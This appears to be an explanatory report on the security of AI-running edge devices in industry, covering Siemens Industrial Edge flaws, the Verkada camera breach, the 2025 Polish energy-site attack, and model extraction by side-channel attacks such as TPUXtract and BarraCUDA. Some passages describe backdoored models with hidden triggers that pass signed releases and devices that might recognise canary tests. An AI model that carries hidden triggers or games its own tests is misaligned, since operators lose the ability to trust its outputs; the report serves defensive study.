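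Siemens plans no fix for 19 versions of the kit, each for two types of processor. Siemens says that devices on unmaintained versions can move to a newer version that includes the fix. But the builder has to offer that upgrade. If the builder has dropped the product or gone out of business, the plant can only follow Siemens' other advice and let only trusted parties reach the device over the network. Given how long industrial equipment stays in use, some plants will probably be in this position.

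This was the kit's second such flaw in nine months. In April 2025, CERT@VDE's *Weak Authentication Vulnerability in Industrial Edge Device Kit* described a different weakness that also let an attacker without a login impersonate a legitimate user. CISA's *Siemens Industrial Edge Device Kit* rates the earlier flaw's severity at 9.3.

Siemens (2026) reported in April that its management service did not properly check who was opening a remote connection to a device. An attacker who found the right port and message header could tunnel through to any device with remote access switched on. The flaw, CVE-2026-33892, received a severity score of only 7.1, or 5.1 on the newer version of the scale, partly because the attacker still had to get past the device's own login. On devices without the January fix, however, that login was also flawed. An attacker could in principle have used the April flaw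 to reach such a device and the January flaw to get into it, even if the plant had followed the advice about network access and kept the device off the internet. No one has publicly reported such an attack, and Siemens has fixed the management service.

### The Verkada breach

Siemens' advisories describe what an attacker could have done, but hackers did breach the security camera company Verkada in 2021, using its central access to reach 150,000 of its customers' live cameras. Oesch and colleagues, citing the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), report that the hackers also obtained audio recordings, physical addresses and customers' Wi-Fi credentials. Verkada had not required unique and complex passwords, encrypted its customers' data or set up proper network controls. In August 2024 the FTC announced action against the company over charges that it had failed to secure the videos.

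Running AI on the cameras did not stop the hackers, because access rights determine who can view the images, wherever they are analysed. People buy security cameras to watch buildings remotely, so the cameras need a channel that carries live video out. The hackers used the access that came with that service and did not need to attack the model. Breaking into the cameras individually, at one minute each, would have taken 104 days.

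An industrial camera that reports only "person" or "no person" would expose less, as long as nobody changes its software. But a management service is designed to change software, so an intruder who controls it may be able to install an app that sends out the pictures. The circuit board stations in Siemens' example already send pictures to the cloud for retraining.

Verkada's cameras watched buildings and didn't control machines, so the breach shows how far central access can reach but not how an intruder could damage equipment. Its scale also depended on Verkada having access to all its customers' cameras. If a plant runs Industrial Edge Management on its own network, an intruder can reach only that plant's devices, at most 1,000 per installation by the 2020 figures. A vendor's cloud management service can be better staffed, but a break-in there could affect many customers at once.

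### Would plants be safer without central management?

The usual defense of central management is that devices outside it go unpatched and fail unnoticed. Siemens points out that without its AI Asset Manager, updating the model on fifty stations at three sites would take fifty manual operations. This is a sales argument, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. At half an hour per station, each update would take 25 hours plus travel, so a plant would probably update less often.

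CVE-2025-40805 supports the reply. To respond to it, a plant had to know which devices it owned and which software version each ran, and then replace that software. A management service can do this in an afternoon. Without one, a plant has to send someone to every cabinet with a USB stick, which can carry malware.

The argument justifies an inventory and a way to deliver updates, but not every other power a management service may have, such as permanent remote access or permission to write to controllers. According to Siemens' manual, the devices can work offline and need a connection only for maintenance. A plant could therefore enable remote access for a repair and switch it off afterwards, which would have closed the route that the April flaw opened. Cutting the connection altogether would be safer against intruders, but the plant would lose its live monitoring. Central management with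 few permanent powers is the better choice for a fleet of fifty devices, but a plant with two or three devices in one room may be better off without central management.

### Signed updates, staged release, rollback and separate roles

The publisher of a signed update uses a secret key to produce a signature for the file, and the device refuses any file whose signature doesn't match. This stops someone on the network from swapping the file in transit. Signing doesn't help if the publisher's own system is compromised, because an approved file may itself be malicious, as Oesch and colleagues point out. The device also has to enforce the check, and some equipment at the Polish energy sites attacked in December 2025 had it disabled.

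A staged release, which starts with a few devices, catches faults that show up quickly, such as a model that rejects every board, but it can miss rare ones. Suppose each station inspects 2,000 boards a day and the new model misses a defect found on one board in 100,000. A single trial station would encounter that defect about once in 50 days, so a week's trial would probably end before the defect appeared. All fifty stations together would encounter it about once a day. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger in a model can make the failure even rarer. Staging also delays urgent security fixes for the devices updated last.

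Operators can send devices test inputs with known answers. Oesch and colleagues call these inputs canaries and consider them the main way to detect a backdoor that arrived through the official release process, because the backdoored model has a valid signature. But no finite set of tests covers every trigger, and a compromised device might recognise the tests and answer them correctly.

Rollback can't recall boards that a faulty model has already passed, and it doesn't reach offline devices. Attackers can also misuse rollback, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. An intruder who could reinstall a version of the software from before January 2026 would bring back the faulty login check.

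Devices therefore need to let operators restore earlier versions while preventing attackers from doing the same. Oesch and colleagues propose a list for each device of the approved versions of its model and of the software that runs the model. A plant could then allow the inspection model to return from version 8 to version 7 while blocking any system software older than the security fix. Remote attestation can help check that a device matches its list.

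Separate administrator roles limit what one stolen account can do. Siemens advises customers to keep privileged accounts for administration and use ordinary ones for daily work. A plant could also have one person approve a model and another release it. Bosch Rexroth, which makes a competing automation platform, divides authority between itself and app publishers. The publisher signs the app, and Bosch Rexroth signs the list of privileges it may use. Someone who stole the publisher's key could issue a malicious app but couldn't give it new privileges.

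Roles offer less protection against a flaw like CVE-2025-40805, since the attacker gets the impersonated user's access, and that user may be an administrator. The flaw could also mislead an investigator, because a device that accepts an intruder as a particular engineer will probably log the intruder's actions under that engineer's name.

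## The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and severe cold, attackers damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and stopped a turbine at a plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They also tried to wipe computers at a larger heating plant and at a manufacturing company. The targets were conventional automation and ordinary computers, not learned models, so the attack doesn't show how such models fail or how someone might deceive them. But it is relevant to any small computer that a company leaves unattended at a remote site and manages over a network. A gateway running a learned model behind the same firewall, with the same factory password, would have been just as easy to break into.

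Most of the public evidence comes from CERT Polska, a national team that handles computer security incidents in Poland. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report*, from January 2026, covers the farms, the larger heating plant and the manufacturer. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, from August, covers the smaller heating plant. The only learned model in either report is a language model that CERT Polska thinks wrote most of the attackers' script for destroying files at the manufacturer.

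### What stands at a grid connection point

The turbines or panels of a farm feed a substation called the grid connection point, where a transformer raises the voltage from 30,000 to 110,000 volts. The company that runs the regional grid, the distribution system operator, watches the farm from there and can send it commands. Nobody works at the substation, so everyone who needs it reaches it remotely. It typically contains:

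- An RTU, the grid operator's remote link to the substation.
- An operator's screen, often a Windows computer, which shows the substation's state on site.
- Protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate the part where they occur.
- Serial device servers, which translate between network traffic and serial lines, an older and simpler kind of data connection.
- A cellular router, which links the substation to the grid operator over the mobile network, usually as a backup.
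- A firewall that separates the parts of the local network and doubles as a VPN gateway.

Polish grid operators typically require their own communication with the substation to use a serial link and one of two protocols made for remote control. The link carries readings and commands but not general network traffic, which makes it harder for an intruder in the substation to break into the operator's network.

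### Firewalls, factory passwords and an unused signature check

At every affected farm, anyone on the internet could reach the VPN login, which accepted a password without a second factor such as a code from a phone. The attackers gained administrator rights on the firewalls, but CERT Polska could not establish exactly how because the attackers erased the logs. Some of the firewalls had known flaws for long periods that let an outsider run code on them. Owners in this industry also commonly reuse accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password could have given access to several farms.

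Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments, which is standard advice. This didn't help, because the attackers controlled the firewall that separated the segments. They probably stole the password of a VPN account with access to every segment. If they had no such account, they could have rewritten the firewall's rules instead.

Most of the farms used Hitachi RTUs, which still had a factory account with permission to replace the firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. The attackers uploaded a corrupted version, and the RTUs then kept restarting without ever working. RTUs from the Polish manufacturer Mikronika also had factory passwords, and the attackers erased the software on them. They disabled the serial device servers in the same way at every farm, and protection relays in two cases. The relays' factory account would have been off if the installers had followed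 the manufacturer's instructions.

From version 13.2.1, Hitachi's RTU could check the signature on an update to guard against corrupted firmware, but the owner had to switch the check on. Of the four firmware versions that investigators found at the farms, only the newest included the check, and nobody had enabled it. Even with the check enabled, attackers might have bypassed it through a flaw that Hitachi fixed in version 13.7.7.

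Changing a password was simpler, and some evidence suggests it worked. At some farms, the operator's screen had an administrator password other than the factory or installer's default. The attackers tried and failed to break it, and left those computers undamaged. Part of the attack ran automatically through the devices in order of network address, and it stopped within a segment as soon as one attempt failed. One device with a changed password may therefore have protected the devices after it in that segment.

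The manufacturers blamed how customers had set up the equipment. According to SecurityWeek's *Default ICS Credentials Exploited in Destructive Attack on Polish Energy Facilities*, Hitachi Energy cited "insufficient cyber-hygiene within the broader system environment", and Mikronika's security chief, Tomasz Szała, said the attackers had used only default credentials. The manufacturers described the farms fairly but left out their own choices. Installers in a hurry often leave a device's default settings unchanged, and these devices worked with a factory password and, in Hitachi's case, with the signature check off.

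The attackers changed settings on some of the operators' screens on 8 December, three weeks before the damage, and scanned the network at every farm with Mikronika RTUs on Christmas Day. Someone watching those networks would have had a chance to notice. At the larger heating plant, security software detected the file-destroying program as it started to overwrite decoy files and halted it on more than 100 machines, but nothing comparable stopped the damage to the RTUs.

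Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* explains why small energy sites make easy targets. Dragos, an industrial security company that worked on the response, points out that these sites are numerous and widely spread, have tight budgets and depend on remote access. Many are too small for the security rules that apply to large power stations. Owners also tend to configure them identically, so an attack that works at one site works at the next. Dragos sells protection for such sites, so it has an interest in the argument, but every point applies equally to a manufacturer's fleet of edge gateways.

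Outsiders can find much of this equipment in other countries too. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (2026), a study prompted by the attack, used internet scans to identify 66,379 computers belonging to solar installations in more than 150 countries. The scans counted systems visible from the internet, many of which may have good passwords.

### Why the farms kept generating

The RTU passes messages between the farm and the grid operator, but it does not run the turbines. The turbine manufacturer Vestas describes the usual division of work in a brochure for its plant controller. The controller regulates voltage and power at the connection point in real time, takes target values from the grid operator, and works independently of the wider supervisory system. The Polish farms may have used other equipment, but a similar division would explain why they kept producing electricity after their RTUs failed.

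Suppose the grid operator has told a wind farm to limit its output to 20 megawatts. The farm's controller stores that figure and adjusts the turbines as the wind changes. If the RTU fails, the controller can still enforce that limit. But the operator can no longer see whether it is doing so, and can't lower the limit to 10 megawatts when a nearby line overloads without telephoning someone or sending a technician.

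Engineers call these two failures loss of view and loss of control. CyberScoop's *After major Poland energy grid cyberattack, CISA issues warning to U.S. audience* quotes CISA as saying that the farms continued production, but the grid operator could not monitor or control them as intended. Restoring the link also took longer than after an ordinary fault, because the attackers had given the serial device servers new passwords and unreachable network addresses. The owners could not simply log in and restore the old settings.

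When messages stop arriving, the robot in the imagined safety camera example slows down, but a wind farm keeps running. Both responses are reasonable, because stopping a robot loses some production, while a communications fault that switched off 30 power sources at once could turn a minor problem into a serious one. However, equipment that keeps running may follow an out-of-date instruction for hours, and so may a hybrid edge system that loses its cloud link.

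Local control protects against a lost connection, but not against an intruder who sends harmful commands. CERT Polska judged that the attackers' access put electricity generation at risk of disruption. The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland's power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says* reports that Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had tried to operate the equipment or only to cut communications. Operating the equipment would have required detailed knowledge of how each site was set up, whereas breaking it required only a factory password.

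Accounts differ on how bad the outcome could have been. According to CERT Polska, losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at that time. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* says that a sudden loss at peak demand could have led to cascading failures. Both can be true, because CERT Polska's analysis applies only to the conditions of that period. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives almost the same number for the customers who get heat from the larger plant, and does not predict a power cut on that scale. For the farms, CERT Polska's assessment is more reliable because it is based on an analysis of the capacity at risk.

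### From a wind farm into a heating plant

The smaller heating plant produces both heat and electricity. Its steam turbine and the system that treats its process water stopped at about seven in the morning on 29 December. The staff restored both quickly enough that no customer lost heat or power.

Investigators traced the attack to a controller inside the plant, a WAGO PLC with a built-in mobile modem. It had no connection to the public internet. Its SIM card belonged to a private mobile network, often called a private APN, which a grid operator used to communicate with outlying sites. A mobile carrier provides such a network to one customer and keeps its traffic separate from everyone else's, and companies tend to treat it like a private cable.

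CERT Polska reconstructed the route as follows:

1. The attackers took over the firewall at a wind farm. From there they could reach the page and login service for administering the farm's mobile router.
2. They logged in to the router and used it to relay their traffic into the private mobile network.
3. From 18 December they searched that network for other devices and found the heating plant's WAGO controller, which still accepted the factory password.
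4. They used the controller as another relay, this time into the plant's internal network. It could reach both the supervisory system and the controllers of important processes.
5. They explored the plant for a week and on Christmas Day connected to three Siemens PLCs.
6. On 29 December they switched PLCs into stop mode and set passwords that kept the staff from restarting them. They also disabled seven serial device servers and three network switches.

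The only connection between the wind farm and the heating plant was that they used the same mobile network. CERT Polska knows of no earlier real attack that entered an industrial network this way. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the attackers needed no malware at the plant, because every harmful step used a normal function of the equipment. Signed firmware would therefore not have protected the equipment against a stop command.

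The serial link that the grid operator required between its network and the wind farm's RTU served its purpose, and CERT Polska describes no intrusion into the operator's own control system. But the router that carried this traffic was also connected by network cable to a segment behind the farm's firewall, and could be administered through that connection. The operator had specified how data should travel to the RTU but had set no requirements for the router's other interface, including who could log in through it.

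| Boundary | Protection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to wind farm | VPN login without a second factor | Attackers gained administrator rights on the firewall |
| Wind farm's RTU to grid operator | Required serial link | No reported intrusion |
| Wind farm's network to mobile router | Login with a changed password | Attackers logged in |
| One device on the mobile network to another | None | Attackers found the heating plant's controller |
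| Mobile network to heating plant | Login with the factory password | Attackers took over the controller |
| Heating plant's network to its firewall | Login | Repeated attempts failed |

Nobody has established how the attackers learned the router's password. The router makes the installer choose a new one at the first login, and the installer had done so. The Hacker News checked the published flaws in the router's software and found none that would have revealed the password to an outsider. Either reuse of one password at several sites or an unpublished flaw would explain how the attackers got it.

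The heating plant's owner could do little to prevent the parts of the attack that happened outside the plant. It depended on the grid operator to configure the mobile network safely and, because that network allowed any device to contact any other, on the security of a wind farm it had no dealings with. CERT Polska asked organisations that use private mobile networks and found that this setting was common in Poland. It believes the same is true abroad, but gives no figures for either.

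The most direct remedy is client isolation, a setting that stops devices on the mobile network from contacting one another. It would have closed the direct route from the farm to the plant. Most outlying sites should lose little from this, because they only need to communicate with the control centre. However, only the party that manages the network can switch the setting on, and a plant may not be able to check whether it is on. CERT Polska therefore advises any organisation that can't inspect the network's configuration to trust the network no more than the internet. The heating plant could have followed that advice on its own by changing the factory password, blocking access to the controller's administrative page from the mobile network and limiting what the controller could reach inside the plant.

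Official advice elsewhere is less cautious. On 30 July 2026, nine days before CERT Polska disclosed the attack, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency listed private mobile networks among the isolated setups that waterworks should consider, according to The Hacker News. The advice is still reasonable for a waterworks whose controllers anyone can now find on the internet. But a private network isolates a device only from the public. If a manufacturer connected gateways in fifty customers' factories through one such network, an intruder in one factory could have a path to the other forty-nine.

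### A stopped turbine and missing logs

The plant's staff didn't realise that anyone had attacked it. Maintenance was under way when the turbine stopped, so they assumed that the contractor's engineers had made a mistake, and they reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks that day. Without those attacks, the inquiry might well have ended with the contractor.

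CERT Polska now asks companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* contrasts this with the narrower reporting duties in NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive. This stoppage took more than three months to explain, and no national team could spend that long on every turbine that trips. But the reports would still let CERT Polska notice when several odd failures happen on the same day, as they did here.

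The investigation took so long largely because the best records were stored on the devices. The attackers destroyed some of those records, and the plant's staff unintentionally destroyed others.

| Device | What happened to its records | What investigators recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls at the wind and solar farms | Attackers reset them to factory settings | No complete logs from any of them |
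| Mikronika RTUs at the farms | Attackers erased the devices | Part of the logs, with the manufacturer's help |
| WAGO controller at the heating plant | Attackers damaged its storage; staff then tried a factory reset | Nothing useful |
| Siemens PLCs at the heating plant | Staff reset them to restart the plant | Nothing; Siemens confirmed the loss |
| Mobile router at the wind farm | Attackers reset it to factory settings | A list of events, including logins |

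CERT Polska worked backwards from the stopped turbine. Logs of traffic on the plant's network pointed to the WAGO controller, but the controller would no longer start, and a laboratory examination of its memory recovered nothing. The investigators guessed that someone had connected the controller to the internet by mistake, but ruled this out by checking which devices of that type had been visible at Polish internet addresses. They turned to the private mobile network only after they learned about the SIM card, and traced the attack from there to the wind farm.

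Investigators then filled much of the gap from two sources. The mobile carrier had its own logs of traffic on the private network, which the attackers had not erased. The wind farm's router had also kept its list of events, which showed repeated successful logins in December. Versions of the router's software before 7.07 preserved that list through a factory reset to help with fault-finding. A newer version would probably have erased it, so the lack of an update helped the investigators in this respect. Parts of the route are still inferences. CERT Polska found that times in the mobile network's logs matched those in the plant's, and concluded that the attackers "most likely" relayed traffic through the WAGO controller.

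The loss of the Siemens logs is harder to criticise than the missing passwords. The attackers had locked the PLCs, people needed heat in freezing weather, and a factory reset followed by reloading the backups was a quick way to get the turbine running. The staff began at about 7:30, and the attackers remained active in the network until about 10:10. Stopping to preserve evidence would have prolonged the outage. The staff's decision was consistent with NIST's priorities for plants, which put safety and availability first.

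A plant can avoid that choice if its devices send their records to another machine as they create them. CERT Polska recommends central logging for devices that connect a plant to a private mobile network, where the devices support it. Logs that reveal tampering are also useful, but they can't bring back a record whose only copy was on an erased controller. Where a device can't send its logs elsewhere, staff could load the backup onto a spare and set the original aside for investigators.

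The inquiry would have been even harder if the WAGO controller had been running a learned model. The damage to the controller's storage would probably have destroyed the model file and any local record of the model's inputs and outputs. Investigators would also have had to consider a third explanation for the stoppage, that the model had made a wrong decision, with very little evidence to test it.

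### Two Russian agencies

Investigators agree that the attackers were probably Russian but have disagreed about which service they worked for. In January, CERT Polska found that the servers and hacked routers used in the attack largely overlapped with those of a group that Cisco calls Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) reported that analysts link this group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. Before CERT Polska's finding, the group was known for spying on energy companies, and nobody had publicly tied it to a destructive attack.

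ESET, whose security software blocked the file-destroying program at an energy company, attributes the program with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group that researchers and Western governments link to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. ESET bases this on similarities between Sandworm's earlier work in Ukraine and both the program and the way the attackers spread it. Dragos attributes the attack with moderate confidence to a group that overlaps with Sandworm. CERT Polska made the same comparison as ESET but found the similarities too general to establish that Sandworm was responsible.

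One attribution is based on network infrastructure and the other mainly on malware, and both could be partly right. ESET attributes only the file-destroying program to Sandworm. It says another group may have gained access first and handed it over, as ESET had confirmed happening in Ukraine in 2025. ESET also acknowledges a reason to doubt its attribution, since Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland were either covert or disguised as ransomware.

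In July 2026 the UK government and EU member states backed the FSB explanation, attributing the attack on Poland's energy grid to the FSB's Centre 16. The European Union's *Cyber / Russia* blames the same centre for sabotage in Poland against "combined heating and power plants", in the plural. Neither statement includes technical evidence, though the governments may have unpublished intelligence.

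CERT Polska did not name an attacker for the smaller heating plant in its August report, but a separate attacker seems unlikely. The attackers entered the plant from one of the hacked wind farms and disabled the plant's serial device servers in the same way as those at the farms.

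## Copying a model from a device in the attacker's hands

The attackers in Poland worked over networks, but someone who gets hold of an edge device can also copy the model inside it and look for the model's weaknesses unobserved. Model extraction means recovering a model's structure, its weights or a working imitation without the owner's permission. A competitor might do it to avoid the cost of training a model. A saboteur might do it to find inputs that fool the copy, since they may also fool every device that runs the same model.

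### What possession adds to queries

A visitor can test the imagined safety camera by walking in front of it and watching whether the robot slows, but each attempt gives one answer and takes place in full view of the staff. Someone who has the camera on a workbench can show it 30 pictures a second, day and night. They can also access its stored files and debugging ports and measure its electromagnetic emissions.

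The easiest way to copy a model from a device is to take its stored files. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed research on copying models from phones and similar devices. In one study they cite, researchers searched 16,500 Android apps and extracted 211 models, of which developers had encrypted only 19.2%. A later study of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of the models had no protection. These figures may not hold for industrial devices, since anyone can download a phone app. There seems to be no similar count for industrial devices.

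A copied model file may be of little use by itself, because the thief still has to work out what the inputs and outputs mean. Industrial software can make that easier. Siemens' platform, for example, packages the model with the code that prepares its data, so a thief who copies the package gets both.

Manufacturers use debugging ports to load and test software. If a port stays open after production, it may let anyone with the right cable read the device's memory. This can expose the model even if the stored file is encrypted, because the device has to decrypt the model in memory before running it, as Nayan and colleagues explain.

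An attacker who can't read the device's files or use its ports can still measure the chip's power use and electromagnetic radiation, which vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. Engineers call this kind of unintended signal a side channel. Encrypting the model file doesn't remove it, because the chip has to calculate with the decrypted weights.

### Structure, weights and imitations

A model's structure is the number, type and size of its layers and the connections between them. The structure can't make decisions without the weights, and it may not be much of a secret, because many developers start from a published design. An attacker who has both the structure and the weights has an exact copy of the model.

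An imitation is a different model that the attacker trains on the device's answers. The attacker doesn't need the original model's structure or weights, but the imitation won't make all the same mistakes. It can still be good enough for sabotage. Oesch and colleagues note that inputs designed to fool an imitation are likely to fool other models built for the same task, even if their structures differ.

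### TPUXtract and BarraCUDA

Two laboratory experiments show what an attacker can learn from a device's emissions. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the structure of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running models on small devices. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2025) recovered some of a model's weights from the graphics processors of two Nvidia Jetson boards.

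| | TPUXtract | BarraCUDA, older board | BarraCUDA, newer board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Google Coral Dev Board | Nvidia Jetson Nano | Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano |
| Recovered | Type and settings of each layer, no weights | 9,564 parameters from the first two layers | 316 weights from the first layer |
| Accuracy | 99.91% of settings, averaged over 18 models | Correct value ranked first | Correct value ranked first |
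| Measurements | One for each candidate setting of a layer | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time | About 3 hours per layer | 10 days to record, 1 to 2 to align, then 6 minutes per weight | 1 day to record, 1 to align, then 5 minutes per weight |
| Equipment | Probe on a motorised table, oscilloscope, triggering hardware | Probe, oscilloscope, graphics card for analysis | Same |
| Attacker must | Know the software used and be able to run other models on the device | Know the model's structure and inputs, and have an identical device | Same, and choose the inputs for some layers |

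Kurian and colleagues worked through each model one layer at a time. A layer on this chip can have 5,530 combinations of settings. They ran the candidates on the device, recorded the emissions of each and looked for the best match with the recording of the target model. At three hours per layer, the smallest of their 18 models (28 layers) would take three and a half days and the largest (242 layers) a month.

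The few errors were small. In one model, the method got 307 of 308 settings right, and its one mistake was counting 963 nodes in a layer that had 965. But the 99.91% figure doesn't cover the whole structure. In 17 of the 18 models, some layers combine the outputs of several earlier ones, and Kurian and colleagues assumed that the attacker would guess those connections correctly. They also set up a pin on the board to signal when each inference began. A finished product might not have that signal, and one that accepted only signed models would stop an attacker from loading the candidates onto it.

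BarraCUDA relies on the fact that a chip can't add up a whole layer at once. It keeps a running total, and each step adds one input multiplied by one weight:

new total = old total + (weight × input)

If the attacker knows the old total and the input, each possible weight would produce a particular new total and a slightly different emission. Horvath and colleagues tried about 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight and picked the one whose predicted emissions best matched the recordings. They could then calculate the new total and move on to the next weight. One recording is far too noisy, so they needed millions. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, gives the number as about 15 million for the Jetson Nano, somewhat below the upper limit of 20 million in the original paper.

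Neither experiment produced a working copy of a model. The 9,564 parameters are less than 1% of a model with millions. At six minutes per weight, one computer would need more than 11 years to extract a million weights, though a thousand computers could do it in about four days. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the means to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

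Quantisation meant the attacker needed far fewer recordings to recover the 8-bit weights on the newer board. But it also makes the attack harder in deeper layers, where the chip combines four weights in a single step and the attacker has to consider 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256 values. Setting three of the four inputs to zero would get around this, and it worked on a small network with a single layer. Horvath and colleagues didn't establish whether it works in the deeper layers of a real model.

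The dairy's valve monitor also runs on a Jetson Nano. Its model does little more than reproduce a threshold rule, so an attacker could learn almost as much by reading the published study. An emissions attack is worth the effort only if the model is expensive to train or widely used.

### From one copy to the whole fleet

An attacker who copies the model from one of a plant's twenty safety cameras can use its weights to calculate how each small change to a picture affects the model's answer, and search for a pattern that turns "person" into "no person". The other nineteen cameras will make the same mistake when given the same picture, because they use the same weights.

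In October 2026, a research group published two papers on breaking this link by giving each device a slightly different model. In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) first tested existing defences on devices that shared a model. Adversarial training, in which developers include misleading inputs in the training data, blocked none of the attacks. A network with random elements blocked at most 5%, and less than 1% when the attacker could try ten times.

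The VeilNN method adds, splits and merges layers and alters the weights, so that each device has a different model that gives nearly the same answers. It blocked an average of 49% of attacks across five attack methods, so about half still worked on devices the attacker had never touched.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Boundaries*, added random noise to the model's weights without changing its structure. In one test of their method, BMO, altering a tenth of the weights reduced the success rate of a simple attack from 100% to 51%, and altering all of them reduced it to about 32%.

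BMO blocked 61% of attacks on average at moderate noise levels, but this doesn't show that it is better than VeilNN. The BMO tests counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the specific wrong answer the attacker wanted, while the VeilNN tests counted any wrong answer. A camera that outputs only "person" or "no person" has only one possible wrong answer for each image, so the VeilNN figure is probably the better guide for it.

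Both methods become much weaker if the attacker gets the original model that the vendor used to make the variants. Attacks on VeilNN then succeeded 80% of the time, up from 46% when the attacker had only one device's version. Even at its strongest setting, BMO blocked only 46% of attacks. An intruder in the vendor's training system could therefore undo much of the protection without capturing a device.

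An attacker might achieve the same thing by capturing several devices. If each device's weights are the original weights plus independent noise, averaging the weights from 25 devices would reduce the noise to about a fifth. This should work better against BMO than against VeilNN, which also changes the model's structure. Oesch and colleagues want researchers to report how protection declines as an attacker captures more devices, and they consider it an open question whether diversity protects a fleet.

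The experiments used standard image collections, such as handwritten digits and everyday objects, and altered the pixels directly. An attacker in a factory would usually have to put a physical pattern in front of the camera and make it work from different angles and in different light. The results are good evidence that copied models share weaknesses, but they don't show how often a printed pattern would fool twenty real cameras.

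Using different model variants has drawbacks even without an attack. VeilNN reduced accuracy by about 3% on average, and BMO by about 1%. If fifty inspection stations each check 2,000 circuit boards a day, losing one percentage point of accuracy adds 1,000 wrong verdicts daily. The vendor also has to test fifty models instead of one, and two stations may give different verdicts on the same board. Anyone investigating a faulty product would need to know which variant had inspected it.

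### Protecting the model on the device

The obvious first step is to encrypt the stored model, which protects it while the device is switched off. Nayan and colleagues consider even traditional encryption highly effective against large-scale copying. Encryption can slow loading, depending on the device, and the keys must be managed. It may also cover only part of the model. Some devices use an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the manufacturer sets by loading a file, and Oesch and colleagues warn that encrypting this file does not protect weights that the chip loads separately from external memory.

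A trusted execution environment isolates the model from the device's other software, including an operating system that an attacker controls. These environments usually have little memory, so most designs protect only some of the model's layers. This partial protection can fail if the vendor built the model from a public one, because the attacker already knows much of the model's contents. The chip still gives off emissions that an attacker could measure, and researchers have broken into some trusted execution environments by manipulating the processor's power controls.

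Masking splits each sensitive number into random parts and has the chip calculate with those, so no single measurement of the chip's emissions reveals the number. Oesch and colleagues cite designs where this raised the product of chip area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. If the chip stayed the same size, a safety model that normally took 20 ms would take 94 to 108 ms, and a person would walk another 12 to 14 cm before the robot reacted. A manufacturer could instead use a larger chip, which would cost more.

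Shuffling the order of the calculations adds less overhead, but other researchers have recovered the order from the emissions. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) proposes adding side-channel protection to existing Edge TPUs, the chips that Kurian and colleagues attacked.

Another idea is to keep changing the weights without changing the model's answers. In many networks, doubling every number that feeds a neuron and halving every weight that leads out of it doesn't change the result. Oesch and colleagues suggest that a device could change its weights this way each time it starts, which would make it harder for an attacker to average many recordings.

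BarraCUDA's figures suggest that a daily restart would not be enough. On the older board, the attacker would get about 2 million recordings of each arrangement of the weights, a tenth of the maximum needed. But weights on the newer board needed only 300,000 recordings on average, which the attacker could collect within a day. Rearranging the weights for every inference would be safer but would add computation. It also wouldn't protect against misleading inputs, since the model would still give the same answers.

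Hardware-bound models are meant to work correctly only with a secret key that the device holds, so that a copied file is useless on another machine. Oesch and colleagues describe one such scheme from which later researchers recovered information about the key by studying the locked model and querying it. Binding also makes repairs harder. If a gateway fails at night, a spare device can't run the old file, so someone must first issue a version for the new hardware. That delay conflicts with the priority plants give to uptime.

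A hidden mark in the weights can help a vendor prove that it owns a copied model. If every device has its own mark, the mark may also show which device the model was copied from. Neither kind of mark stops a thief from using the model in private.

### What defence research leaves out

Researchers have worked much harder on protecting ownership of models than on protecting the people who rely on them. In their review, Tsiatsikas and colleagues found that about a quarter of attack papers concern intellectual property, compared with half of defence papers. The lack of any defence paper on misleading inputs is all the more striking because the review selected 44 defence papers and only 17 attack papers. (Those numbers add up to 61, although the introduction to the review gives 71.)

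The gap results partly from how the review searched for and classified papers. Its defence search required a phrase such as "on-device inference" or "mobile AI", so it would miss a paper on making models harder to fool if the paper never mentioned devices. Its December 2025 cut-off excludes VeilNN and BMO. It also classified papers by their main technique, so a study that copied a model in order to fool it could be listed under intellectual property.

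Even so, the imbalance is plausible, because the vendor pays for security research and loses money when someone copies its model. If someone fools the model instead, the plant bears most of the loss. A buyer who reads that a device has "model protection" should therefore ask whether it protects the vendor's investment, the plant's decisions or both.

### Fences, factory passwords and second-hand devices

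Most attackers who want to disrupt a plant don't need to copy a model. The attackers in Poland got into RTUs with factory passwords and stopped a turbine without knowing anything about a model. Fences and locked cabinets keep strangers away from the equipment, and staff would probably notice someone who removed a heat sink and took measurements for ten days. Nvidia responded to BarraCUDA by recommending that users prevent physical access. An intruder who breaks into the management service or the vendor's training system may get the complete model at once, instead of a few thousand weights.

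This objection is convincing for a model that only one plant uses, where emissions attacks are a minor risk. It is much weaker for a product sold to many factories, because an attacker can buy the same inspection camera and take it apart at home. Devices also leave plants for repair, resale or scrap, and some stand at unattended sites such as the Polish substations. In all these cases, a sensible attacker would try the stored files and debugging ports first, and turn to emissions only if those failed.

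Whether staff notice an attack also depends on the attacker's aim. They notice a stopped turbine within minutes, even if they misjudge the cause, but they may miss a faulty part that an inspection model has passed. Checking the device's software would reveal nothing in that case, because the attacker hasn't changed it.

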